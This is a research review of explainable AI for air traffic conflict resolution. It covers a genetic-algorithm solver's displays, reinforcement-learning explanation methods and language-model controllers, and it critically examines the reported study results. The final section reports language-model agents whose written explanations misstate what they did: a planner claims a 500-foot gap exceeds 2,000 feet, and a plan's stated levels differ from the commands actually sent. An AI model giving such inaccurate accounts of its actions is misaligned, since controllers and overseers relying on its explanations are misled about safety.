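The conflict resolver in these tests was a genetic algorithm, an optimiser that searches for a good plan by improving a set of candidate plans over many rounds. It was not trained on past traffic. *Genetic Algorithms Applied to Air Traffic Management* (Durand and Gotteland, 2006) had proposed the method for en-route conflicts, and *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

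1. Create a set of candidates. Each one is a complete plan with a trajectory for every aircraft, some changed and some not. The only changes are turns.
2. Score each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the trajectories are, and how many instructions the controller would have to give.
3. Keep mostly the best candidates, but also some weaker ones, so that the search continues to cover different kinds of plan.
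4. Make new candidates by altering the ones that remain (mutation) or combining parts of two of them (crossover).
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally present the best plan found.

For the crossing of A and B, the candidates might include the four plans below. A turning aircraft flies away from its route for 40 NM and then heads back at the same angle.

| Plan | Time in conflict | Extra distance | Instructions |
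|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| A turns right 10° | 8 seconds | 1.2 NM | 2 |
| A turns right 15° | 0 | 2.7 NM | 2 |
| A and B both turn right 15° | 0 | 5.5 NM | 4 |

Turning only A by 15 degrees is better than turning both aircraft because it is shorter and takes fewer instructions. It is better than the 10-degree turn only if eight seconds of conflict is scored as worse than 1.5 NM of detour, as it would be in any sensible scoring system.

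The project's papers often call this solver machine learning, and some controllers said they would need to know more about how the "machine learning" worked before they could trust it. An instructor could explain the solver's three criteria in a minute, but couldn't explain TAPAS's neural network that quickly. However, none of ARTIMATION's displays showed the criteria or how the solver weighed them.

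### The three displays

The simplest display, which the researchers call the black box, shows the proposed trajectories, with each aircraft in its own colour. Labels along the paths give the controller's instructions and their order, and a line marks the smallest distance between the aircraft.

The heat map also shows the trajectories that the solver tried while searching for a solution. The researchers blurred each trajectory slightly and summed them, so that areas with many safe trajectories appear green and areas with many unsafe ones appear red. Aircraft A would have a red area around its present course and green areas to the left and right.

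The storyboard is a short series of pictures showing where the aircraft are at each step of the plan, sometimes followed by an alternative that works but is less efficient. It also includes a "limit solution", which shows what the controller would have to do after waiting as long as possible.

| The controller's question | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conflict is this about? | The aircraft and their paths | Also where they would conflict | The aircraft and their paths |
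| Which aircraft limit the choice? | Not shown | Partly, from the red areas | Not shown directly |
| Why this manoeuvre? | Not shown | Why not an unsafe one | Sometimes, by comparison with an alternative |
| What else would work? | Not shown | Other green areas | Sometimes one alternative |
| What follows? | The path, later instructions and smallest distance | The same | The position at each step |
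| How long can I wait? | Not shown | Where green gives way to red | The limit solution |

The "black box" therefore already includes a preview of the solution's effects, the feature that TAPAS's participants valued most. The experiment compared a preview alone with a preview plus more information. No option gave only an instruction, such as "A, turn right 15 degrees".

The heat map has an advantage over the decision trees in TAPAS's flow planner because it uses trajectories that the solver itself evaluated, whereas the trees were a second model that imitated the first. The map can still mislead, because a genetic algorithm searches mostly among promising plans and may have barely searched an area that has no colour. Where green and red overlap, an aircraft can pass safely only if another one also changes course, which is hard to see from the colours.

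The colours also use a stricter limit than the 5 NM separation minimum. Green means that the aircraft stay more than 7 NM apart (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*). If A turns right 15 degrees, it must start within about 16 seconds to meet the 7 NM limit, but it can start up to 97 seconds in and still keep 5 NM. The storyboard's limit solution is close to the separation minimum, so the two displays could suggest very different deadlines for the same turn.

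### How the experiment worked

Twenty-one people took part. The 2024 paper's abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but its methods section and Cartocci and colleagues give 11 experts and 10 students. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The experts' average age was 41. The students, with an average age of 22, were about to leave the school for their first control centre.

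The researchers built 10 scenarios from traffic recorded in 2016, set in a fictitious training sector. To make some of them harder, they added aircraft to the conflict or changed the surrounding traffic. Three controllers checked the difficulty. Each scenario had four steps:

1. Watch the traffic for 45 seconds.
2. Study one of the three displays for up to 60 seconds, with the option of moving on after 30.
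3. Draw the solution you would give.
4. Answer questions about the proposed solution.

Each participant saw every display in three scenarios, the first of which was a warm-up. The order of the displays varied between participants. During the session, sensors recorded brain activity and skin conductance.

### What nine experts said

The best-known scores from the experiment do not cover all 21 people. The 2024 paper does not say which participants they come from, but the same figures appear in an earlier paper by Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, which attributes them to nine experts tested in July 2022. An average of 4.56 is also possible with nine whole-number ratings but not with 21.

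| Average rating out of 5 by nine experts | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand", easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The same, hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| The same, hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| "I felt confident when using the tool" | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
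| "I would like to use this tool in the future" | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The second question matters more for traceability, and the explanations made almost no difference to its ratings. The experts could apparently work out the reasons for easy conflicts from the solution itself, which left little room for improvement. Neither explanation raised the score on hard conflicts, even though there was plenty of room. The ratings measure only whether people felt they understood. Nobody asked them to name the aircraft that ruled out another turn, or to predict what the solver would do if that aircraft were gone.

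The 2022 paper concludes that more explanation increases trust and awareness of the situation. Its evidence for trust is the difference between average ratings of 2.89 and 3.22, or three rating points in total across nine people. In the full group, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

The experts gave practical reasons for their preference. One said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". The coloured areas covered other information and made it hard to see which aircraft were in conflict. Red was also a bad choice, because controllers' screens use it for situations that need immediate action. Several experts thought the storyboard would need a second screen.

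### Experts and students

The students were more positive than the experts about almost everything. They reported understanding the solutions better, trusted them more, and expected a greater benefit to their work. The papers report that students generally favoured the heat map, but when asked which display they preferred, six of the 10 chose the solution alone, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Students who liked the heat map said it let them find their own solution. Participants also saw that it could help them route an aircraft around something the solver did not take into account, such as turbulence.

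Experts also compared the solver's plan with their own and assumed that theirs was better until shown otherwise. Students treated both plans as equally good candidates and more often began to doubt their own when the two differed. Hurter and colleagues describe this as greater openness and trust. But if the solver were wrong, the experts' habit would be safer, because students could be persuaded to give up a sound plan for an unsound one without being able to judge the advice.

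Some of the experts' objections concerned the plans themselves. The solver tended to change the course of only a few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers sometimes move several so that no single flight takes the whole delay. The solver's tendency results from counting instructions, and controllers could have understood it immediately if the display had included a line such as "fewest instructions; A flies 2.7 NM further". The heat map and the storyboard show a lot about trajectories, but neither explains this choice.

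### Brain activity and a result that points both ways

Cartocci and colleagues analysed the brain recordings of all 21 participants, comparing only the heat map with the bare solution. They measured mental workload by dividing the strength of theta waves at the front of the head by that of alpha waves towards the back. Theta waves tend to strengthen with mental effort and alpha waves to weaken, so a higher ratio suggests more effort.

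The ratio was lower with the heat map (*p* = 0.034), and experts and students showed the same pattern. This conflicts with the experts' complaint that the heat map was demanding. But the effect was small, with the choice of display accounting for 1.6 per cent of the variation in the ratio. A lower workload is also not clearly an improvement, because people may work less hard either when a picture makes the problem clearer or when they have stopped checking the solution. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors, which would help to distinguish these two possibilities, and call their results exploratory.

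A second measure compared alpha waves on the left and right of the forehead, which some researchers interpret as a sign of whether a person is drawn to something or put off by it. The result favoured the heat map, but not significantly (*p* = 0.070).

Their other main finding, that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map than without it (*p* = 0.048), is harder to accept. It is based on two questions, whether people would like to use the tool and whether they liked the interface. The 2024 paper combined answers to the same two questions from the same number of participants and found the opposite, a significant preference for the solution alone (*p* = 0.033).

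The experts' scores suggest that the 2024 paper reports the direction of the effect correctly. Averaged over the two questions, the nine experts gave 3.5 to the solution alone and 2.5 to the heat map. For the heat map to score higher overall, the students would have had to prefer it by about as much as the experts preferred the solution alone. The effect of the display would then have differed sharply between the groups, but Cartocci and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind (*p* = 0.427). Their statistical test shows that willingness differed between the displays, and it was most likely lower with the heat map. They have made the project's data public, so anyone can check this.

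### Is explanation unnecessary?

Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary and advise against giving any when a controller has to decide very quickly. The experts' preference for the bare solution is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small sample. If each of the 11 had been equally likely to choose the bare solution or one of the others, all of them would have chosen the bare solution only about once in 2,000 trials. The small sample is a bigger problem where the study found no difference. With 21 people, a useful effect of explanations on trust or understanding could fail to reach statistical significance.

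It is less clear whether the experts were rejecting explanation itself or these particular displays. The solution alone looked much like the tools they had used for years, while the heat map and storyboard were new to them and came with only a short briefing and one warm-up scenario each. Hurter and colleagues accept that such brief training can hardly overcome a preference for familiar tools. The displays also had faults unrelated to explanation, such as the red areas and the clutter. A short text next to the solution would avoid both faults, but neither ARTIMATION nor TAPAS tested one.

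The experts' main argument was time pressure, but they were under little of it in the experiment. Everyone had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, with no other traffic to handle. The researchers therefore learned that controllers expected the explanations to take too long, but did not learn how long they took. That expectation deserves weight because the experts know their work. Unmanned Airspace reports on another, more realistic trial at ENAC, in which eight licensed controllers spent three days separating traffic with and without resolution advice, but the report gives no results.

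The most serious gap is the same as in MAHALO. Neither of the two papers by Hurter and colleagues describes a scenario in which the proposed solution was deliberately wrong, so the experiment could not measure appropriate reliance. When every solution works, a display that helps people find errors can only slow them down. Participants drew the solution they would have given, so if some proposals had been unsound, the drawings would have shown who spotted the error and what they would have done instead.

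The experts warned that once controllers trust a tool, they may carry out its suggestions without checking them. Cocchioni and colleagues want the system to explain itself when it disagrees with the controller, but they also recommend transparency for tasks without tight time limits. In conflict resolution these two recommendations contradict each other, because a disagreement over A's turn would arise with perhaps a minute left to settle it. Like the controllers in TAPAS, many participants suggested a simple display with more detail on request as a compromise.

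### Explanation in training

Hurter and colleagues see more use for the explanatory displays in training, where nobody has to decide in seconds. Five of the nine experts interviewed in July were interested in this use. A trainee could solve a conflict, compare the result with the solver's plan, and use the heat map to discuss other solutions with an instructor. Once trainees had learned how the solver tends to resolve conflicts, they could work with the simpler display. EASA would count such training as latent explainability. The project did not test such training, and participants disagreed about which display would be best for it.

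Two controllers warned that students who start too early might copy the solver before they develop their own strategy. The three criteria lend some support to this warning because they score each plan as if the controller will issue every instruction on time. Trainees who copied the solver might therefore learn to maintain separation but not to ensure it.

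## Deep reinforcement-learning agents that expose what drives their choices

ARTIMATION could draw its heat map because its solver tries many trajectories before choosing one. A trained policy calculates a value or probability for each action directly from the current traffic, without trying out alternatives, so an explanation has to come from that calculation. Researchers have measured which inputs affect the result most, split the result into parts that a person can interpret, and changed the traffic to see whether the action changes. Nearly all of this work has been done in simulators, and controllers have tried very little of it.

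### Saliency and a zone that never moved

Saliency measures how much a network's output would change if one of its inputs changed slightly. Mehmeti and colleagues calculated it for their deep Q-network, which steers one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by choosing between a left turn, a right turn and no turn. Its six inputs describe the aircraft's position, heading and distance from the target, and the position of the zone's centre. The saliency of input *i* is

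|∂Qmax/∂*s*(*i*)|

where Qmax is the highest of the three Q-values. If moving the aircraft 0.1 NM east lowers the highest Q-value by 3 points, its east–west coordinate has a saliency of 30 points per nautical mile. The researchers normalised the six results at each step and drew them as a bar chart.

Mehmeti and colleagues show the charts for one flight of 315 steps. During the first 140 steps, the bars for the zone and the target were both substantial. Between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, the zone's coordinates had the highest bars. After that, the distance from the target dominated. They conclude that the agent first concentrated on safety and then on reaching its goal.

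The charts cannot support this conclusion if the zone was always in the same place, as it seems to have been. The paper describes only one zone, centred at (20, 20), and describes only the aircraft's heading as random at the start of a flight. If the zone never moved, the network received 20 for both of the zone's coordinates in every training example. It could then have learned which part of the airspace to avoid from the aircraft's coordinates, without using the zone's.

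The gradient for the zone's east–west coordinate is then arbitrary. Each unit in the first layer multiplies this coordinate by a weight and also adds a constant. Because the coordinate is always 20 in training, increasing the weight by 1 and reducing the constant by 20 leaves the unit's output unchanged. The Q-values and the flight path also stay the same, but the gradient for that input changes. Two networks that behave identically could therefore have very different bars for the zone, and the training data would provide no basis for preferring either. The bars can still rise and fall during a flight because different units become active as the aircraft moves, and this can easily look like changing concern about the zone.

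The distance bar has a related problem. The distance from the target cannot change while the aircraft's coordinates stay the same, so no such case occurred in training. Of the six bars, only the heading bar describes a change that can happen by itself.

Developers could fix the first problem by training the network with the zone in many different places. They could then move the zone and check that the aircraft flies around its new position.

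Saliency would still be a poor guide to the crossing of aircraft A and B. The policy imagined earlier has Q-values of 61 for turning A right, 58 for turning it left and 12 for doing nothing. If bringing B a mile closer lowered all three values by 5 points, B would have a high saliency but no effect on the choice. Finding out what favours the right turn would require the gradient of the difference between the values for right and left. A gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. Moving C half a mile would leave B's descent just as unsafe, so C could have a saliency near zero even though it rules out that descent.

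Mehmeti and colleagues did not test the charts with controllers. They present saliency as a first step and plan to add reward decomposition and counterfactual explanations.

### Separate values for safety and efficiency

A single Q-value combines every objective in the reward. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead trained one network for safety and another for efficiency. Their agent flies one aircraft to a target through traffic that follows fixed routes at the same altitude. It chooses among nine combinations of speed change (faster, slower or none) and turn (left, right or none). The setting is "free flight", in which aircraft choose their own paths without a controller.

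The efficiency network learns from a reward of 1 point for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.0001 for each step. The safety network learns from penalties of 0.5 for a loss of separation and 1 for a collision. The split works because expected values add up. If the reward at each step is the sum of two parts, then

Q(*s*, *a*) = Qefficiency(*s*, *a*) + Qsafety(*s*, *a*)

The agent uses the two parts to choose an action:

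1. Calculate both values for each of the nine actions.
2. Take the average of the nine safety values as a threshold.
3. Discard every action whose safety value is below the threshold.
4. Of the rest, choose the action with the highest sum.

Wang and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary deep Q-network on 500 random cases with five routes and 500 with ten. Both agents received the positions and speeds of the three nearest aircraft.

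| | One combined Q-value | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that ended in a collision, 5 routes | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| Flights that ended in a collision, 10 routes | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Average steps to the target, 5 routes | 214 | 321 |
| Average steps to the target, 10 routes | 217 | 316 |

The agent with separate values was much safer, but its flights took about 50% longer. With ten routes, it still collided on one flight in 50, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept. Safety probably improved mostly because the agent discards actions in step 3. Adding the two values back together should rank the actions much as a single Q-value would, so the split would not by itself make the agent more cautious.

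The split is useful to a controller because it gives each alternative its own explanation. The table applies it to the crossing of A and B, using invented values. In this example, a loss of separation subtracts 100 points, and later events count for less.

| Option | Safety | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn A right 15° | −4 | 65 | 61 |
| Turn A left 15° | −4 | 62 | 58 |
| Turn A right 20° | −1 | 58 | 57 |
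| Do nothing | −80 | 92 | 12 |
| Descend B 1,000 feet | −95 | 90 | −5 |

The controller can see why the right and left turns differ by three points. Both pass B at 7.4 NM and are equally safe, but the left turn takes longer. A 20-degree turn is slightly safer but requires a longer detour. The descent would hardly disturb the traffic flow, and the program rejects it only because it is unsafe. A saliency chart cannot show these comparisons because it has one bar for each input and no row for the left turn or the descent.

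The table does not show that C makes the descent unsafe. It could also mislead a controller who mistook the threshold for a safety standard. The threshold is the average safety value of the options, here −36.8, and it correctly excludes the last two. But if the controller waits four minutes, the aircraft passes B at 1.5 NM with a 15-degree turn and at 2.0 NM with a 20-degree turn. Both turns break the separation minimum, yet if they were the only options, the better one would still be above the average, so a display should not label an option "safe" just because it passed this test.

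Values from real networks are also harder to interpret than invented ones. Wang and colleagues show a safety value of 0.1352 for a situation with no traffic nearby and −0.0013 for one close to other aircraft. The dangerous situation correctly has the lower value, but the numbers do not correspond to any risk or distance. The safety network only receives penalties, so a correct prediction cannot be above zero, as 0.1352 is. Read literally, −0.0013 would mean that the agent expects almost no penalty in the dangerous situation.

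Comparing actions is more informative. In the dangerous situation, the efficiency network favoured accelerating and turning left, towards the target, while the safety network favoured turning right. The agent accelerated straight ahead, which a user can see was a compromise between the two networks' preferences.

Hermans (2021), in *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had already found a similar error. This master's thesis from Delft covers conflicts between two aircraft. Its network receives the traffic as an image of the solution space diagram and predicts separate values for losing separation, for the number of instructions and for straying from the route. The network made a sensible set of predictions, but thirty seconds later it gave a positive value for losing separation, which can only bring penalties. Hermans suspects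 that the method that adjusts the weights during training caused the error. Nobody would have noticed it in a single combined value, so the split is a good tool for developers even where its numbers would confuse a controller.

The separate values must also be calculated for the same plan. If the safety value were calculated as if the safest action followed each turn, and the efficiency value as if the fastest did, the two columns of the table would describe different flights. Hermans avoids this by training each value on the next action with the highest total value.

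In another test, Hermans added a reward for passing in front of the other aircraft, as some controllers prefer to do. The network learned to pass in front. The chart showed that the value for the route slightly favoured passing behind, but the value for the preference outweighed it. With personalised advice of the kind MAHALO tested, a chart like this could show the controller that the program advises a left turn because of a preference and not for safety. Hermans designed the charts for developers, and neither Hermans nor Wang and colleagues tried theirs with controllers.

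### The Bluebird agent and its imagined trial

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses two networks. The policy network gives each action a probability, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations, but only by a limited amount at a time.

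The agent controls two aircraft at the same level in an artificial sector. Every six seconds it can turn either aircraft ten degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its reward penalises straying from the route and giving instructions too close together. The safety penalty is

(*d*/150 − 1) · exp(−(*m*/5)²)

where *d* is the present distance between the aircraft and *m* their predicted miss distance, both in nautical miles. For A and B it comes to −0.62 if nobody acts, −0.24 after a 10-degree turn by A, −0.07 after 15 degrees and −0.01 after 20. The agent therefore loses points minutes before the aircraft would get too close, which trains it to ensure separation and not only to maintain it.

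The agent's inputs are less reassuring, because they omit the predicted miss distance and the second aircraft's heading. For each aircraft, the agent receives the turns needed to reach its next two waypoints, its distance from the centre of its route, and the time since the last instruction. It also receives the distance between the two aircraft and the turn that would point the first at the second. All ten numbers would be the same if B were at the same place but flying south along its route, away from the crossing, instead of north towards it. The agent could tell the two cases apart only if the layout of the sector's routes indicated which way B was flying. No explanation method can recover information that the agent never had, so a developer should read the list of inputs before computing any saliency.

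A controller would not give seven separate 10-degree turns, so Carvell and colleagues combine them. They query the policy for an action, update the aircraft's assigned heading without letting any time pass, and query it again. When the policy stops turning that aircraft in that direction, the program issues the total as one clearance, such as "turn right 70 degrees". The combined clearance is easier to understand but harder to explain, because the reason for its size lies in the separate queries. For example, explaining why aircraft A should turn 20 degrees and not 30 means explaining why the third query produced no further turn.

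With the first agent, the aircraft lost separation once in 100 test runs. With a second agent, which could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly and had a similar amount of training, they lost separation nine times. The first agent, however, gave an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run, nearly three a minute for two aircraft. The paper does not test any method of explanation.

The project's published case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, goes much further, describing an agent that passes the same kind of course as human trainees and then advises a controller on live traffic over London. It calls this a "plausible near-future scenario" and notes that the agent is still in simulation-based research. It states that the agent has completed the course, but later reports that assessors have used the course on rule-based and optimising agents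 and leaves open whether the reinforcement-learning agent should take it. The agent, simulator and course are real, but the live trial is imagined, and the case study gives no results for any explanation method.

Its list of candidate methods is still useful. One is to show the controller the critic's prediction, because a sudden drop may mean the situation is getting worse. The case study acknowledges that a low prediction means only that the agent expects less reward. For A, the cause could be a likely loss of separation or a long but safe detour.

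Another candidate is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each action. It measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the actions. Entropy can be a misleading warning sign, as A and B show. If the policy gives 48 per cent each to a right and a left turn, entropy is high even though both turns work. Entropy is low if the policy gives 99 per cent to a descent for B because it has the wrong level for C, yet that advice is dangerous.

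### What would have changed the advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would have led to a different action. Huber, in a dissertation on explaining deep reinforcement learning, generates such explanations for agents that take images as input. The Bluebird case study gives an example in controllers' terms: the agent turns an aircraft because another is closing from the right, and would not have turned it if the other had been 5 NM further away.

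For the crossing of A and B, geometry gives a standard to compare the agent with. If B were further back along its track, A would pass in front of it, and the miss distance would be 0.71 times the extra distance. Five extra miles would give only 3.5 NM, so A would still have to turn. It could hold its heading once B was 7.1 NM further back. A developer can find out where the agent's advice changes:

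1. Move B back along its track by half a mile.
2. Recalculate every input that depends on B's position.
3. Run the policy again and record its advice.
4. Repeat until the advice changes from a turn to no action.

If the advice changes at 8 or 9 NM, the agent is leaving a sensible margin. If it changes at 4 NM, the agent would leave some conflicts unresolved. If the agent still turns A when B is 30 NM further back, B is probably not the reason for the turn, even if a saliency chart highlights B.

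Step 2 is easy to get wrong because moving B back by 7.1 NM changes both its distance from A, from 56.6 to 61.8 NM, and its bearing, from 45 to 50 degrees right of A's nose. A tester who changed only the distance would put B further away on the same bearing, still on course to meet A. The agent would correctly keep advising a turn, and the tester might wrongly conclude that B's position did not matter. Permutation importance, another method on the case study's list, can go wrong in the same way because it shuffles one input at a time among recorded situations.

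The same procedure can test whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a display ranks the surrounding aircraft by their influence on the advice. Testers can move the highest-ranked aircraft out of the way in many situations and count how often the advice changes, then do the same with the lowest-ranked aircraft. If the advice changes about as often in both cases, the ranking does not reflect the aircraft's actual influence, even if it looks convincing.

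An agent like the one Wang and colleagues trained takes only the three nearest aircraft as input, so removing one of them brings in a fourth, which may be what changes the advice. The limit also creates a problem for the explanation. B is 57 NM from A, so three aircraft closer than that would push B out of the inputs, even if none of them was in A's way.

### Policies for many aircraft

*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain and Yang, 2020) adds an attention network to PPO so that the same policy can handle any number of surrounding aircraft. As in TAPAS, attention gives each of these aircraft a weight. The weights were meant to improve performance, but the Bluebird case study considers attention a promising source of explanations for its own agent. Those explanations would share the weakness of TAPAS's heat map, which shows that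 an aircraft mattered but not how it affected the decision.

*Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation* (Guo, Zhou and Wei, 2022) presents different explanations for different users. Every 12 seconds, its PPO policy chooses whether each aircraft should speed up, slow down or keep its speed. Pilots and controllers would see a surrogate decision tree, with the most influential factors marked on a map. Certification staff, who have more time, would get a form of saliency computed from many slightly altered copies of the traffic situation. The program records how the probability of the chosen action changes in each copy, then fits a linear model that predicts those changes from the inputs. Each input's slope is its saliency. An advantage over the gradient of the highest Q-value is that this method explains the action rather than how good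 the situation is. But the inputs include both positions and the distances between them, so altered copies can again describe impossible traffic. Guo and colleagues evaluated the explanations on simulated traffic with several crossing routes.

More recent work comes closer to the questions a controller would ask, although neither of the two methods described here was developed for aviation. Boggess, Kraus and Feng, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, generate answers to "When", "Why Not" and "What" questions about agents that each make their own decisions. A controller might ask a "Why Not" question such as "Why not descend B?" *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation* (2026) builds the explanation into the policy by having it respond to a few key features. The researchers measured faithfulness as well as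 brevity. The modified networks performed better than the originals, which is evidence that a more readable network need not perform worse.

Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, a thesis from TU Wien, built three kinds of explanation for conflict resolution and tested them on people. The first uses SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a decision among the inputs, to show which aircraft influenced it most. SHAP compares the output with and without each aircraft, for every order in which the aircraft could be added, and takes the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the policy turns A right with these probabilities:

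| Aircraft present besides A | Probability of a right turn |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Only B | 40% |
| Only C | 5% |
| B and C | 90% |

With only B present, the policy often has B descend instead, and C's presence rules that out. Adding B raises the probability by 35 points if C is absent and by 85 if C is present, so B's share is the average, 60. Adding C raises it by 0 or 50 points, so C's share is 25. This share credits C with blocking the descent. A gradient would miss that effect because it reflects only small movements of C. The controller would still have to work out that C's 25 points refer to the blocked descent.

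Hamm's second explanation is a heat map of the actions the policy would take in different situations. For A, it could show every position of B at which the policy would turn right, turn left or do nothing, putting many counterfactuals in one picture. The third changes the agent itself, giving it one part for following the route, another for evading traffic, and a readable rule that selects between them. A controller could immediately see whether A was turning because of B or because its route bends there, but the reason for choosing left or right would remain hidden inside a network.

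Twenty-six people from industry and science took part in the evaluation. The explanations improved their understanding by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task, and raised trust by 0.22 on a five-point scale. The gain in understanding is encouraging, especially after ARTIMATION, where explanations made almost no difference to how well experts felt they understood a solution. The small rise in trust is harder to judge, because more trust is better only when the advice deserves it. The results also combine all participants, who were not necessarily controllers.

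The attention weights in TAPAS are the only explanations taken directly from a network that working controllers clearly had on a display during a trial. The controllers' reported comments were mostly about other parts of that display. Controllers have not yet tried a comparison like the one between A's right and left turns, with safety and efficiency shown separately, although it would fit in one line beside the advice.

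## Reasons given in words: language models and fixed phrases

A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can write a new explanation beside the advice for each conflict. Alternatively, a conventional program can insert the results of its calculation into a fixed phrase. The language model can answer questions that nobody planned for, but its answer may have little to do with why the program advised the turn. Anyone with the calculation can check a fixed phrase against it, but the phrase covers only what its designers foresaw.

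### A language model that controls traffic

In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun let language models control aircraft in BlueSky, an open-source simulator. In a longer thesis with the same title, Andriuskevicius (2024) explains that they tried this because a language model, unlike TAPAS's network, might give a clearance and the reason for it together.

A language model only produces text, so the researchers gave it five tools, which are small programs that run when the model writes their names and inputs. With these tools it can:

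- list every aircraft's position, heading, level and speed
- get details of each conflict, such as the time and distance at the closest point
- watch the traffic for a set time
- send a command to an aircraft
- search a library of past conflicts.

The result of each call goes back to the model, which then chooses its next action. In one example with three converging aircraft, it looked up the traffic, turned one aircraft to a heading of 225 degrees, checked again, and sent another down 2,000 feet to resolve the remaining conflict. One version of the system gives the whole job to a single model. Another splits it among a planner, which writes a plan in ordinary English; an executor, which turns the plan into commands; and a verifier, which checks the result and plans again if necessary.

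The library grows as the agent works. After each conflict, the system creates a new entry:

1. Write a short description of the conflict.
2. Label each command "do" if it removed at least one conflict and "don't" if it did not.
3. Make the commands relative, so that "descend to 18,000 feet" becomes "descend 2,000 feet".
4. Have the language model add a reason for each label.
5. Remove the callsigns, convert the description into a list of 3,072 numbers, and store the entry.

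The agent searches the library by describing the current conflict. The library returns the entry with the most similar description among those with the same number of aircraft and the same type of conflict.

The test had 120 scenarios with two, three or four aircraft that would collide very soon unless someone acted. The table shows how many each version resolved.

| Version | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
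|---|---|---|
| One model | 62 | 112 |
| One model with the library | 91 | 119 |
| Planner, executor and verifier | 115 | 116 |
| The same three with the library | 115 | 116 |

The best version had one loss of separation and no collisions. But the agents preferred changes of level, and the scenarios contained at most four aircraft, so an aircraft changing level would usually enter empty airspace. The same preference would be dangerous in the crossing of A and B, where aircraft C blocks B's descent.

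The library may also have made the test easier. The researchers kept 110 entries "out of a possible 120", which suggests that the entries came from the 120 test scenarios. If so, the agent could look up solutions to the conflicts it was tested on, and GPT-4o's result without the library, 112 resolved, is a better guide to how it would handle new conflicts.

### Newer models, often without reasons

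Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, but the later studies used different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. *AirTrafficGen* provides one sign of progress. Models had to lay out traffic so that no two aircraft would interact. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this every time at four of the five scenario lengths tested, while Llama 3.1 405B left about one interacting pair per scenario. The task required models to understand traffic geometry, but not to control the aircraft afterwards.

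Other researchers have trained small language models to separate aircraft without explaining their decisions. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to choose whether a delivery drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Training raised the share of correct choices from 27 to 88 per cent. In simulated traffic, 52 to 77 per cent of the trained model's drones finished without a near collision, depending on the scenario, compared with 5 to 20 per cent before training. To save time, the researchers limited each answer to 10 tokens, or pieces of words, which leaves little room to explain the choice.

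The "correct" choices in this study came from hand-written if-then rules. The opaque network therefore imitates readable rules, which is the reverse of the approach in TAPAS's flow planner. A controller could learn more about the intended behaviour from the rules than from the model.

In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (2026), Xue, Verma and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to steer one aircraft past five others. Its success rate reached 96.1 per cent, compared with 65.9 per cent for the baseline. The model receives the traffic situation in sentences but is instructed to return only one of five turns. The decisions of a language model used this way are as hard to trace as those of any other learned policy.

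Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested more recent general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the controller's role in a radio conversation. The models answered a pilot's 36 recorded transmissions from a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay, and another model, GPT-5.5, graded the replies. On average, the nine models scored about 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but 2.1 for giving the right instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 4.24 for callsigns and 2.86 for correctness. A human expert who regraded 180 replies gave higher scores but also ranked correctness lowest.

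These scores do not measure how well the models would resolve conflicts, because the models had no radar picture and often lacked the information to give the right instruction. Adding a transcript of another flight to the prompt made the replies more like a real controller's but did not significantly raise their overall grade. The difference between sounding right and being right still matters for explanations because, as Ghazanfari and colleagues point out, listeners use fluency to decide how closely to check what they hear.

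### When the words and the action part

Andriuškevičius and Sun describe their agents' explanations as human-level, but their experiments measured only whether the aircraft stayed apart. No controllers rated the explanations, and the failures the researchers published show several ways an explanation can go wrong.

In one, the Llama planner sent two aircraft to 15,500 and 16,000 feet and explained that the 500 feet between them was "more than the required 2,000 ft". Anyone who reads this carefully will notice the mistake. A GPT-4o plan for four aircraft is more deceptive:

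| Aircraft | Planned level | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| FLIGHT1 | Stay at 26,200 ft | None |
| FLIGHT2 | Descend to 25,000 ft | Yes |
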